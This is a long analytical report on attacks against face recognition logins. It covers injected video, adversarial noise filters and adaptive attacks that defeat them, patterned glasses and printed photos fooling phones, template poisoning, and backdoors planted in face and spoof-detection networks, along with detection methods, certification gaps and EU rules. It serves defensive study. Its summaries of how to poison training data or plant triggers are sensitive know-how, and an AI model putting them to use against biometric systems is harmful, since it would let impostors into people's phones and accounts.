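All these clues come from a device that the attacker may control, so he can try to falsify them. He can also replace the virtual camera with hardware, such as the USB device that deceived Windows Hello in 2021. Combining several clues protects a bank better, because the attacker then has to make the video, camera details and motion data agree.

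Standards for testing defences against injection attacks are newer than those for presentation attack detection (PAD), which laboratories test under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification for injection attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), in November 2024. It leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard and excludes the evaluation of cryptographic protections as secure elements, so a product that passes may still have a weakness in how it signs its images.

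In June 2026, the test laboratory iBeta began testing products against the European specification up to Level 3, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European text and should appear in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft. ISO set up a joint group of biometrics and information security specialists because injection involves both fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the standard will probably grade attacks by how hard they are to detect and block. Until it is published, a claim of "ISO-certified liveness" covers fakes held up to a camera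 and does not show that a product detects injected video.

### Filters for adversarial noise

An uploaded photograph may show a real face but contain faint noise that makes the network give a wrong result. JPEG compression removes some of this noise because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Blurring the image or rounding its brightness values has a similar effect. Randomisation resizes or shifts the image by an unpredictable amount, so the attacker cannot know exactly which pixels the network will receive.

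Filtering every image also removes some detail from genuine faces. FaceGuard, a system that Deb, Liu and Jain published in 2023, avoids this by cleaning only suspicious images. During training, one network generates adversarial faces, a second (the detector) learns to tell them from real ones, and a third (the purifier) learns to remove the changes. On the Labeled Faces in the Wild photographs, the detector was 99.81% accurate against six kinds of attack that it had not trained on. At a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%, an ArcFace network under attack accepted 34% of genuine pairs without the purifier and 77% with it.

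A filter can look much stronger than it is if testers use only attacks designed without knowledge of it. Suppose a filter replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter raises one pixel by 2 levels and lowers the next by 2. The average change is 0, so the filter removes the attack. An attacker who knows about the filter raises both pixels by 2, and the whole change gets through. Testers who used only the first attack would conclude that the filter stops 100% of attacks, even though it has no effect on the second.

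Randomisation has the same weakness. Suppose the filter randomly picks one of ten versions of each image, and an attacker who doesn't know the versions submits a picture that works on only one of them. He has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. An attacker who knows the ten versions can look for a picture that works on most of them.

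Published defences have failed once attackers took them into account. Kilany and Mahfouz report that cropping, rescaling and other transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues were surprisingly effective against three existing attacks on ordinary images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then included an approximation of those transformations in the attacker's calculations, and the network's accuracy fell to zero (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). They examined nine recent defences and broke six completely and one partly.

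Kilany and Mahfouz also note that attackers can bypass many detectors. The six attacks in FaceGuard's test target the recognition network, so the 99.81% result is little evidence of how FaceGuard would perform against an attacker who also designs the image to deceive the detector. The winner of the 2025 face recognition competition, which blurred its input, was also tested on attack images prepared on a different network.

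Filters still make attacks a little harder because they leave attackers fewer patterns to choose from. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, filters helped far less than adversarial training but barely reduced accuracy. They do little against coloured glasses, which are far too large for compression or mild blurring to remove.

### Printed glasses and printed photographs

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) that printed, patterned spectacle frames could fool face recognition networks when worn in front of a camera. Three of the researchers wore the frames. In each of six combinations of wearer and network, the network failed to recognise the wearer in at least 80% of images. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. It worked in at least 87% of images in four combinations, but in only about 16% in the other two.

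The researchers knew both networks completely, and neither system had PAD. The networks matched faces against fixed lists of 10 and 143 people, so a pattern only had to make the target the best match on the list. A phone instead requires a close match to one template.

In January 2021, the Chinese company RealAI reported a test of face unlock on 20 phones. Its researchers made patterned glasses from a photograph of the owner, and a different person wearing them unlocked all 19 Android phones within about 15 minutes. The other phone, an iPhone 11, did not unlock. RealAI sells security products for AI systems, but the result still suggests that the Android phones' liveness checks offered little protection against a live person wearing such glasses.

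Newer independent tests have used a simpler fake, a photograph of the owner. Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and fooled 133 of them (64%) with a printed photo. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. NL Times' *Dutch watchdog finds most smartphones can be unlocked with just a picture* (2026) reports that the Dutch consumer group Consumentenbond fooled 92 of 133 phones still on sale (69%), up from 43% three years earlier. The two groups tested some of the same models.

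Even the €1,250 Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra failed the Dutch test, while every Apple and Google phone tested passed. Samsung appears to have improved since, because its Galaxy S26 series passed the Which? test.

A phone that a photo can fool fails the consumer groups' test but can still comply with Android's rules, which limit how often a fake may succeed. Speight reports that Fairphone classifies its face unlock as Class 1, where a single type of fake may succeed up to 40% of the time. A fake that succeeds 40% of the time has a 78% chance of unlocking the phone at least once in the three attempts that class allows, if the attempts are independent.

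### Tests of remote verification

The US Department of Homeland Security tested six active and 12 passive presentation attack detection (PAD) systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems refused real users rarely enough to be acceptable, but only one missed attacks rarely enough. Two of the active systems were acceptable on the first measure and three on the second. The table shows three of the better systems.

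| System | Type | Real users refused | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| IDEMIA Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| An unnamed system | Active | About 6% | 0% |

Paravision's result shows that a system can perform well without gestures. IDEMIA's system took an average of 23 seconds per transaction, while Paravision's took 2.3 seconds for processing, which excludes the time the user spent taking the picture.

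Poor light can make a good system unusable. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 volunteers and three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to refuse 1% of real users. In office light, seven of the nine refused fewer than 3% of real users on every phone, but in dim light only one did. The researchers' statistical model predicts that a typical system's refusal rate would rise from 1.4% in office light to 5.4% in dim light. One system in dim light refused 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 but only 4% of those photographed with a Galaxy S22.

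The study did not include any attacks. But a vendor who loosens the PAD threshold to stop refusing people in dim rooms will generally let more fakes through, so a result from a well-lit laboratory can overstate how secure the system is in practice.

### The dispute over Android's 7% limit

Android measures the spoof acceptance rate (SAR) by adding up the successful attempts with fakes and dividing by all the attempts:

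**SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (U × E)**

E is the number of people enrolled, U is the number of attempts per person, and S₁ is the number of successful attempts against the first person. If testers enrol ten people and make ten attempts on each, seven successes in total give a SAR of 7%. Attempts in which the phone could not get enough data do not count. Fang writes in *Biometric authentication vs. AI threats* that an independent laboratory has to carry out the measurement. Fang works for Fime, a company that offers such tests.

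When Google introduced the 7% limit, it explained that most fingerprint readers had a SAR of about 7%, which made that figure a suitable starting point for other biometrics (Mohan, 2018, *Better Biometrics in Android P*). Google added that the limit might fall as sensors improved. Eight years later, it is still 7% for the strongest class.

The critics Biometric Update quoted want a limit of about 1%. Frances Zelazny of Anonybit called 7% "very very high", and Jay Meier of FaceTec called the standard "laughably bad". Both companies sell biometric products, so they have a commercial interest in stricter rules. Meier mainly argues that many people will use their phone's biometrics to approve passkeys, which replace passwords for online accounts, so a weak check on the phone could let a thief into those accounts too. Google did not explain to the journalists why the limit was so high. It said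 that manufacturers choose which class to build and that it strongly recommends telling users about the class and its risks.

Google based its original reason on what the industry could achieve in 2018, not on how much protection a bank account needs. A 1% limit would cut a fake's chance of success over the 20 attempts that Android allows in Class 3 from 77% to 18%, if the attempts are independent.

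A 1% limit would also be practical to test. If a phone rejected every fake in 300 independent attempts, testers could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of fakes. At Google's estimate of 30 seconds per attempt, that would take two and a half hours. But repeated attempts on one person are not independent, so the testers would need to enrol far more than ten people, which would raise the cost.

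The results from the Department of Homeland Security suggest that a 1% limit would be hard to meet. Even Paravision's system missed 1.7% of attacks, although that figure measures PAD alone and comes from a test with different fakes. The critics have a strong case for a lower limit where a face can approve payments or passkeys. Cutting attempts from 20 to three would reduce the risk almost as much as a 1% limit.

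### Live attackers and template poisoning

Presentation attack detection (PAD) prevents an attacker from poisoning a user's template with a photograph or mask, provided it detects the fake. But an attacker who wears patterned glasses has a live face with real skin and depth, and he can look at the camera, blink and turn his head when asked. The glasses change only how the recognition network encodes his face, which a liveness check does not measure.

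Android's test procedure for spoof acceptance rate (SAR) deals mainly with copies of the owner's face and leaves out attacks that use lights or patterns. Google notes that nobody had shown such attacks to work against depth-based systems, but considers it plausible that future research will. Kilany and Mahfouz describe one attack, ProjAttacker, that projects a pattern onto a live person's face and gets past liveness detection.

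Infrared and depth sensors may still hinder poisoning, because they change what the recognition network receives. A coloured pattern designed for an ordinary camera can look quite different in infrared and adds almost nothing to a depth map. The attacker would have to design an accessory for those sensors, and the study by Lovisotto and colleagues did not test whether that is possible.

A phone could also apply a stricter PAD threshold to template updates than to unlocking. If it wrongly flagged Ana's face in a dim room, it would still unlock but would not use that image to update her template, so the mistake would barely affect her. The stricter threshold would keep more photographs and masks out of the template, but not a live attacker in glasses. The phone could exclude him by blocking updates from any face with a new accessory, but then it would also not adapt to Ana's new glasses.

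## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

Face matching and most liveness checks depend on trained neural networks. An attacker who tampers with the training can plant a backdoor. The network then works normally except on images that contain the trigger, which may be a particular face, a pair of sunglasses or a style of make-up.

### Poisoning a network and poisoning a template

To poison Ana's template, an attacker has to stand in front of her phone and get it to learn from his samples. He can plant a backdoor without touching her phone, but he has to compromise someone who helps make the network. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways a backdoor can get in: training on another company's computers, using an outside dataset, starting from an outside pretrained model, and having an infiltrator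 on the development team.

Template poisoning affects one person, while a backdoor affects every customer who receives the network. Enrolling again removes a poisoned template but not a backdoor, because the phone computes the new template with the same faulty network. The maker has to supply a clean network, and every user then needs a new template because the clean network represents faces differently.

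*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls the poisoning of training data "far from feasible" because attackers often know nothing about the system they face. That is true of a thief with a stolen phone, but the argument is less convincing for an employee of the system's maker, or for a company that sells the maker photographs.

### A face that matches everyone

The clearest example is the "master key" in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021), a backdoor in a system that decides whether two face images show the same person. The backdoored system declares a match whenever one image shows the attacker, whoever is in the other. The attacker needs no disguise and no photograph of the victim.

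The attacker plants this master-key backdoor during training. The network can still work normally for everyone else, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the backdoor only if the attacker took part in the test.

A master key cannot work against every kind of system. Suppose a system compares embeddings by cosine similarity alone, and the templates of N people are at right angles to each other, as those of strangers roughly are. By Pythagoras, the squares of one arrow's similarities to all of them add up to at most 1. If the arrow has a similarity of at least s to each, then:

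**N × s² ≤ 1**

With a threshold of 0.40, one face can match at most six such people. A master key, a face that matches everyone, can therefore work only against a system that decides in another way, such as with trained layers that compare the two images. An attacker facing a plain distance rule has to target particular victims.

### Backdoors in networks that output embeddings

Such a backdoor makes the network produce a chosen victim's embedding when the trigger appears. An all-to-one backdoor lets anyone wearing the trigger pass as the victim, while a one-to-one backdoor works only for one particular impostor wearing it.

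Unnervik and colleagues planted one-to-one backdoors in FaceNet networks. A large checkerboard on the cheek worked in 98.7% of cases on average, but a small square worked in only 39.4%, with wide variation between networks. The small square is harder because the network has to learn very different embeddings for images that are almost the same. Accuracy on unaltered faces fell from about 86% to 84%.

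In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that attack methods developed for classifiers with a fixed list of people worked poorly on open-set systems. The resulting networks made so many errors on clean faces that, as Voth and colleagues note, people would be unlikely to use them. This difficulty does not protect open-set systems for long, because a training loss designed for embeddings makes such backdoors easier to plant.

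Backdoors can also be planted in components other than the recognition network. In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted one in the detector that locates the eyes, nose and mouth, so that the trigger shifts these landmarks and spoils the alignment. The same group's *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (2025) covered 20 combinations of detector, liveness check and recognition network and 15 attack cases, and found that a single backdoor in one component could be enough to bypass the whole system.

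The share of data an attacker has to poison may also be falling. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on general image classifiers. An early method needed to poison 7% of the training images to succeed 90% of the time, while theirs needed at most 0.01%. They did not test face recognition, but if the result carried over, 50 poisoned images would be enough in a training set of 500,000.

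Most of these experiments use software to add the trigger to the image. *Trembling triggers* (2020) points out that an attack's success in practice depends on how closely the trigger shown to the camera resembles the one used in training. A backdoor that responds only to an exact copy is hard to use, but one that tolerates variation is more likely to activate by accident and be detected.

### Backdoors in spoof detectors

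*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, September 2025) showed that the networks meant to catch photographs and screens are vulnerable too. The researchers chose a single fake in advance as the trigger and hid its features in photographs of live faces, where people could hardly see them. The detector learned to treat that fake as live.

| Detector and dataset | Live training images replaced | Average error before and after | Chosen fake accepted |
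|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW | 50% | 12.7%, 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 2.6%, 2.0% | 100% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 8.4%, 8.0% | 43% |

An attacker who can replace half of the live images more or less controls the dataset, so this threat is unlikely to come from someone who can only slip in a few pictures; it would come from a dishonest supplier. Iwamatsu and colleagues say the first attack barely changed the detector's accuracy, but their own figures show its average error rising by half, which a careful maker would notice. The second attack caused no such rise.

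### Controlling and screening the training data

A maker can record where each image came from, limit the share of images from any one supplier, and check that nobody has altered the collection since its release. The limit on suppliers would stop the attack on spoof detectors, which needs half the live images, but would do little against an attack that needs one image in 10,000. A checksum shows that a downloaded collection matches the published one, but not that the published one was clean.

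Data controls also miss backdoors that don't come from the training data. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes how to make a network err only on specific people by editing its weights after training. The maker therefore has to protect the finished model file as carefully as the training photographs.

Screening looks for poisoned images in the training data. Older methods search for images that produce unusual activity inside the network, but struggle with subtle triggers. *From Detection to Correction*, from August 2025, instead showed each image to five general-purpose AI models that can describe pictures, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model looked for stickers, odd make-up or accessories that seemed digitally inserted, and the method flagged an image if at least three models found something.

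A vote among five models caught every poisoned image in two sets of 100 face photographs. It also flagged 1.2% of the clean images in one set and 5.6% in the other. The two sets contained only 27 poisoned images in total, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. One of the five models, GPT-4.1, made no errors on either set and so did better alone than the vote.

Scale is a bigger problem, because screening a collection of 42 million photographs, such as the training set of a model that Unnervik and colleagues used, would take 210 million queries and, at those false alarm rates, flag between 500,000 and 2.4 million clean images. The test images also had make-up or patches added by software. A photograph of someone who really wore a certain pair of glasses contains nothing inserted, so a screener would have only the wrong label to detect.

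### Reconstructing the trigger from a finished model

If the training data are unavailable, a tester can search the finished network for a pattern that behaves like a trigger. Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, described such a method. For each person t on the network's list, it looks for a pattern v that makes clean photographs of other people come out as t:

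**minimise over v: average of L(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ × E(v) + λ₂ × S(v)**

The loss L is low when the network identifies the altered photograph as t. E grows with the number of edges in the pattern, S grows with the pattern's size, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. These two terms favour a compact patch over noise spread across the photograph.

The resulting pattern rarely looks like a real object, so the method compares it with a catalogue of 50 hats, sunglasses, masks, bow ties and false moustaches. It pastes each object onto clean photographs in the position that best matches the pattern. If an object makes the model identify more than 80% of the photographs as the same person, the method reports a backdoor.

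The method's top five candidates included the right type and colour of object for 74% of single triggers, compared with 56% for trying every object in many positions. If the backdoor required two objects at once, the figure fell to 20%. The method more often found some object or pair that set off the backdoor, so it can expose a backdoor without identifying the attacker's exact trigger.

When used to test whether a network was poisoned at all, it caught 94% of poisoned networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors, objects that really do shift the network's output for many faces towards one person. A buyer would still not know whether anyone had planted the backdoor. If one network in 100 were poisoned, only about one in 54 flagged networks would actually be poisoned. The detection and false-alarm rates are both uncertain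 because the test covered ten networks of each kind.

The method fails if the trigger resembles nothing in the catalogue. It also needs the weights, and a list of people to search through.

### Why these methods do not carry over to embeddings

A deployed face network has no such list, so a tester checking whether some pattern makes the network identify everyone as one particular person has no candidate target to start from. The target could be any direction in a 512-dimensional space.

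Even with the original list, the search may take too long. An all-to-one backdoor requires one search per person, but a one-to-one backdoor works only for a particular impostor. The tester therefore has to try every pair of impostor and victim, or about 360 billion pairs for a network trained on 600,000 people. Unnervik and colleagues consider such a search impractical beyond a few thousand people.

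Some newer methods need no labels. One of them, DECREE, looks for the smallest pattern that acts as a trigger in the embedding space, as Chen, Yin and colleagues explain in *FIDA* (August 2026). Their own attack changes features such as eyebrow shape instead of adding the patches that such methods look for, and it evaded the defences they tried. They tested it on networks that estimate race, emotion and age, so its effect on identity matching is unknown.

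### Catching or removing a trigger at use

A system can also examine each image as it arrives. STRIP, a widely used method, alters the image several times and checks whether the result changes. Results for an ordinary face become less certain as the alterations grow, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same result. Chen and colleagues defeated such filters by training the network to respond unstably to the trigger when noise was added.

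Unnervik and colleagues' method compares two networks from different sources. It learns a simple conversion from one network's embeddings to the other's:

**converted e = W × e + c**

Here e is an embedding from the first network, and W and c are a matrix and a vector learned from about 13,000 unlabelled photographs. For an ordinary face, the converted embedding should lie close to the second network's embedding. If a trigger makes one network produce an embedding that matches the victim while the other's still matches the impostor, the two embeddings will differ and the system will reject the image.

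The table shows the results for FaceNet paired with a network from the InsightFace project. FaceNet has a backdoor in the middle column, and neither network has one in the last column.

| Ordinary images flagged | Triggered images missed | Harmless images with the same pattern flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76–91% | 0% |
| 1% | 32–49% | 0–4% |
| 5% | 2–13% | 13–31% |

The system has to reject one ordinary image in 20 to catch most triggers, or about five a day for someone who unlocks a phone a hundred times. If it rejects only 1% of ordinary images, a more tolerable rate, it misses a third to a half of triggers. The method worked even when both networks had backdoors, provided the backdoors differed. But two vendors that train on the same poisoned public collection could end up with the same backdoor.

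*From Detection to Correction* goes further and tries to neutralise the trigger. Its method adds noise to a flagged image until a clean classifier identifies the person correctly, and the paper reports success in every case. This is weak evidence that the trigger has gone, because the method allows changes of up to 139 or 169 brightness levels out of 255, depending on the dataset. In tests by Yang and colleagues, changes of under 2 levels were typically enough to reverse an ordinary network's decision, so noise as strong as this method allows could produce the right name whatever the image contained. The method also requires the right name in advance, which is what a login is supposed to establish. Finally, it requires a classifier trained only on clean data, which would make the poisoned one unnecessary.

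An owner with access to the weights can try to remove the backdoor itself. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) tested this on a classifier trained to recognise 500 people. A simple backdoor's success fell from 83% to 11% after pruning, which deletes parts of the network, and to 3% after further training. The small dataset, with 14 images per person, made the network forget easily, and a backdoor designed to resist removal survived better. Feng and colleagues' attack on general classifiers still succeeded more than 85% of the time after three such treatments.

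### What a buyer of a closed model can check

A bank that buys a closed face recognition product cannot see the training data or the weights. Of the ten earlier detection methods that Unnervik and colleagues compared, eight need the weights, and nobody had evaluated any of the ten on embeddings. Model pairing needs only the embeddings, but many products return just a score or a pass. In that case, the bank could run two products from different vendors and investigate cases where one accepts a customer and the other clearly does not.

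It can also test volunteers in common hats, glasses and make-up, to see whether any accessory makes them match strangers. This might reveal an all-to-one backdoor with an ordinary trigger, but would not reveal a one-to-one backdoor unless the impostor were among the volunteers. Tests should include enrolment from several images as well as single comparisons, because a backdoor that acts only when the system combines images would pass a test of one image at a time, as *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) notes.

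Contracts can cover some of what testing cannot. The bank can ask where the training images and any pretrained networks came from, whether the vendor screened them, and who could change the model file. It then relies on the vendor's answers, which may be honest but wrong if the vendor unknowingly built on a poisoned public model.

None of these studies reports a backdoor in a deployed face recognition product, and no confirmed case appears to be public. Unnervik and colleagues wrote in 2024 that one could only speculate whether such attacks had happened, because thorough detection methods did not exist. A well-made backdoor barely changes a model's accuracy on ordinary images, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are few.

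## Why many deployed systems lack these defences

Tests show that many phones accept a printed photograph, and ERNW showed that a Windows computer without Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) lets an administrator replace a face template. But vendors publish so little about adversarial training, backdoor screening and the detection of poisoned updates that an outsider usually cannot tell whether a product has these defences.

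### Coverage by product

In the table, "absent" means that a test or the maker's documentation shows that the defence is missing. "Unknown" means that nobody has published enough to tell whether the system has it.

| Product | Isolated templates and matching | Checks for fakes | Limits on what a template learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone with Face ID | Yes | Yes, and passes photo tests | Yes: expiry, and a passcode after a narrow failure |
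| Recent Google Pixel | Yes, as Class 3 requires | Yes, and passes photo tests | Unknown |
| Other Android phones | Required only in Classes 2 and 3 | Absent or weak in many models | Unknown |
| Windows with ESS | Yes | Infrared camera, but a mask got through in the BSI's tests | No automatic learning documented |
| Windows without ESS | Absent | As above | As above |
| Door terminals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
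| Cloud comparison services | Unknown | Often the customer's choice | Set by the customer's software |

Lockout is well documented on phones, where Apple and Android both publish their limits on failed attempts. For adversarial training, backdoor screening and the detection of poisoned updates, it is unknown whether any of the systems that could use them do.

The low error rates of the leading algorithms make it very unlikely that their developers used strong adversarial training. But outsiders cannot tell whether a phone discards suspicious samples or whether a vendor has screened its network for backdoors, so the lack of published evidence shows little about whether vendors use those two defences.

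### Computers that cannot isolate face matching

Hardware is the best-supported explanation for one gap, the lack of isolation on Windows computers. An owner cannot add ESS to any machine, because the manufacturer has to build the computer for it. For face login, Microsoft requires:

- an infrared camera whose firmware supports ESS and which works with the standard Windows camera driver
- one of a limited set of chipsets
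- a TPM 2.0 chip and support for the hypervisor's isolated environment
- a firmware table, configured by the manufacturer, that lists the camera as a secure device.

Once the firmware table is in place, Windows restricts access to the settings of devices on the computer's internal connections, and a program that tries to reach them in an unsupported way crashes the machine. The manufacturer therefore has the extra work of testing all the drivers and software it installs or later sends out as updates.

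Thurrott's *Need to Know*, written when Microsoft launched its Copilot+ line of PCs in 2024, reported that few manufacturers had built in ESS because it was expensive and difficult, and that only select premium laptops had it. Microsoft now turns ESS on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, but notes that some have no built-in sensor that supports it, so a buyer could still be unable to log in with their face.

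Older and cheaper machines are a larger problem for companies. TechSpot reported in 2025 that ESS was off by default on many enterprise devices, and that Osswald had found fairly recent machines with certain AMD processors that did not meet the ESS requirements. Biometric Update reported his broader warning that computers without Intel chips may lack a secure camera sensor. Neither report gives the share of office computers affected.

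Even a machine that supports ESS may run without it if the user relies on an external camera. Someone who works with their laptop closed and a camera on the monitor can't log in with that camera while ESS is on. They can type a PIN, buy a fingerprint reader that supports ESS, or turn ESS off. Microsoft warns that cameras outside the protected system may give attackers a way to reach biometric data, but it leaves the choice to the user. On a computer where setup is still pending, the first sensor the user enrols determines whether ESS is on, so starting with an unsupported camera leaves it off.

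Outside Windows, a lack of hardware explains much less. Phones could make learned samples expire, keep the enrolment samples permanently, allow fewer failed attempts or run the angular detector for poisoned updates without new hardware. The lack of a depth camera doesn't fully explain the failures with printed photographs either, since recent Pixels reject photographs using an ordinary camera.

### Buyers compare error rates

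A company choosing a face recognition algorithm can compare error rates in NIST's ranking, but it has no similar ranking for resistance to adversarial examples. A vendor that used adversarial training would probably fall in NIST's ranking, and buyers would have no comparable figure for the added resistance.

Certification adds to this pressure. For its highest certification level for phones and other login devices, the FIDO Alliance requires a false reject rate (FRR) below 5% at a false accept rate (FAR) below 1 in 10,000. The best of the four adversarially trained networks described earlier rejected 48% of genuine pairs even at the looser FAR of 1 in 1,000. The comparison is rough, because FIDO measures these rates per login, which may include several attempts. But a product built on such a network would very probably fail, so a vendor that wants this certificate has good reason to avoid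 adversarial training in its current form.

Users also give manufacturers a reason to loosen their checks. A user notices on the first day if her phone often refuses her, but she may never notice that someone has poisoned her face template. Looser checks therefore reduce complaints at once, while any harm appears later and may be hard to trace.

The need to preserve accuracy does not explain why many systems lack even the less demanding defences. Silently discarding suspicious updates has little effect on the user, and making learned samples expire does not affect the recognition network.

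### What certification tests leave out

None of the main public tests measures whether an attacker can poison a template. The January 2025 version of FIDO's test rules does cover phones that update their templates. The vendor tells the laboratory how many correct matches the phone needs to adapt fully. Testers let the phone learn from its enrolled user, then switch updating off before they measure its errors.

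This makes the measurements reliable, because otherwise each attempt could change the template and affect the next result. It also prevents any impostor's sample from entering a template during the test, so two phones with very different update rules could get the same result, even if one would learn an attacker's face after a single injection and the other never would.

Another gap is that FIDO's certification criteria set no limit on how often adversarial examples may succeed. FIDO notes that the false accept rate (FAR) it measures gives no information about dedicated attacks. Testers also try six simpler and eight more difficult types of fake on 15 people, and since 2023 the fakes have included deepfake videos. The criteria limit how often each type of fake may succeed.

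For remote identity checks, FIDO also considers injection attacks, but the laboratory only has to check that the vendor's description of its protections meets the requirement. It does not have to attempt an injection, although FIDO says that future versions may include such tests. Template poisoning does not arise, because the system compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document and keeps no template that it updates over time.

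| Test | Fakes shown to the camera | Injected images | Adversarial examples | Poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO, login devices | Tested | Not tested | No limit set | Updating switched off |
| FIDO, remote identity checks | Tested | Documents checked | No limit set | No template that learns |
| Android's spoof test | Tested | Not tested | Lights and patterns left out | Not tested |
| NIST's recognition ranking | Not tested | Not tested | Not explicitly covered | Not tested |

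ISO/IEC 19989, an international standard for security evaluations of biometric systems, considers attacks on captured images when they exploit the behaviour of the recognition algorithm, according to a passage that FIDO quotes. It leaves other such attacks to general IT security evaluations. Adversarial examples exploit the algorithm, so an evaluator could include them. But the same passage describes the recognition tests as tests of impostor attempts under the intended conditions of use, which does not clearly require evaluators to try adversarial examples.

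Other schemes also concentrate on presentation attacks. The draft Common Criteria module from Biometrics iTC requires presentation attack detection (PAD) only if the maker chooses the corresponding option. The BSI's guideline for biometric login, TR-03166, has three levels of trust. Its public summary mentions presentation attacks and brute-force guessing, but not poisoned updates or adversarial examples.

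Vendors do respond when a rule requires a test. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* reported in 2025 that a European standard was on track to require certified PAD and injection attack detection from companies that provide officially recognised trust services, such as electronic signatures. Unissey, a French vendor, already had a middle-level certificate for injection attack detection and was aiming for the high level in 2026. A vendor that built a detector for poisoned updates would have no comparable certificate to show its customers.

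### The EU's rule on robustness

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples, but most face logins fall outside this rule.

Template poisoning fits this wording less well, because a template is neither training data nor a pretrained component. The article's general duty to resist unauthorised attempts to alter a system's outputs would probably cover it. Another clause requires makers of systems that continue to learn in use to limit the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. An unsupervised template update resembles a feedback loop of this kind, because the system learns from the faces it accepts. But the network does not change, so a maker could argue that the clause does not apply.

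The rule covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The list reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give three conditions. The system's purpose must be identification, the people concerned must not actively take part, and the system must compare them with a reference database.

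In examples from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a security camera is high-risk, while systems that unlock a phone, log a customer in to a bank or open an office door are not. A camera that checks for banned fans at a stadium entrance is also not high-risk, because visitors actively step in front of it. The European Commission's *Recital 17* justifies excluding logins and access control on the grounds that they are likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process many people's faces without their involvement.

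That reasoning concerns surveillance more than security. A stolen bank login can seriously harm one person without threatening the privacy of a crowd. As a result, the robustness rule mostly covers searches of photo galleries and leaves out phones that update their owners' face templates through daily use. Adversarial examples and backdoors matter in gallery searches, but template poisoning through the camera is seldom possible there.

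The rule does not yet apply even to the systems it covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Makers also lack a technical standard that defines how much robustness is enough. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and until a standard defines that level in measurable terms, two makers could reasonably choose very different levels.

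### Secrecy and old equipment

A company choosing door readers can't ask for a safer update rule if no vendor explains how its readers learn. Vendors have some reason to keep the details private, because poisoning became much harder in the experiments when the attacker did not know the network. But a vendor can keep its network secret and still state that learned samples expire or that every update needs a PIN.

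FIDO's procedure shows that a vendor can also disclose its update rule in confidence. The laboratory must already know whether the product adapts its templates and how long this takes. It could test the rule against an attacker and publish only the result.

Old equipment probably prolongs some of these gaps, but figures on the service life of door terminals and their networks are hard to find. An operator might delay replacing a network because every employee would then need a new template. At two minutes per enrolment, enrolling 1,000 employees would take more than 33 hours. The operator could instead create the templates from saved photographs, but it would then have to keep photographs that a thief could also use.

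The AI Act may give some operators another reason to delay adding defences. A private company that installs a remote identification system in November 2027 can keep it outside the robustness rule as long as its design does not change significantly. Replacing the network to make it more robust could count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the rule.

### The case for spending on other defences first

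A vendor can reasonably argue that most of the missing defences address rare attacks. Poisoning can take up to ten accepted samples, and the attacker needs the victim's phone for each one. Someone with that much access, such as a partner or a colleague, may be able to watch the victim type her PIN instead.

Attackers have easier methods than poisoning the stored face template, such as showing the camera a photograph. Suppose that 10,000 thieves each hold a phone that allows three tries and accepts a photograph 40% of the time. Ten of them try to poison the template, and the rest use a photograph. If the tries are independent, photographs open about 7,800 phones. Better presentation attack detection that cut the photograph's success rate to 7% per try would prevent about 5,900 of those break-ins. A perfect detector for poisoned updates would stop at most ten thieves from making their access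 permanent, and would not prevent their first unlock.

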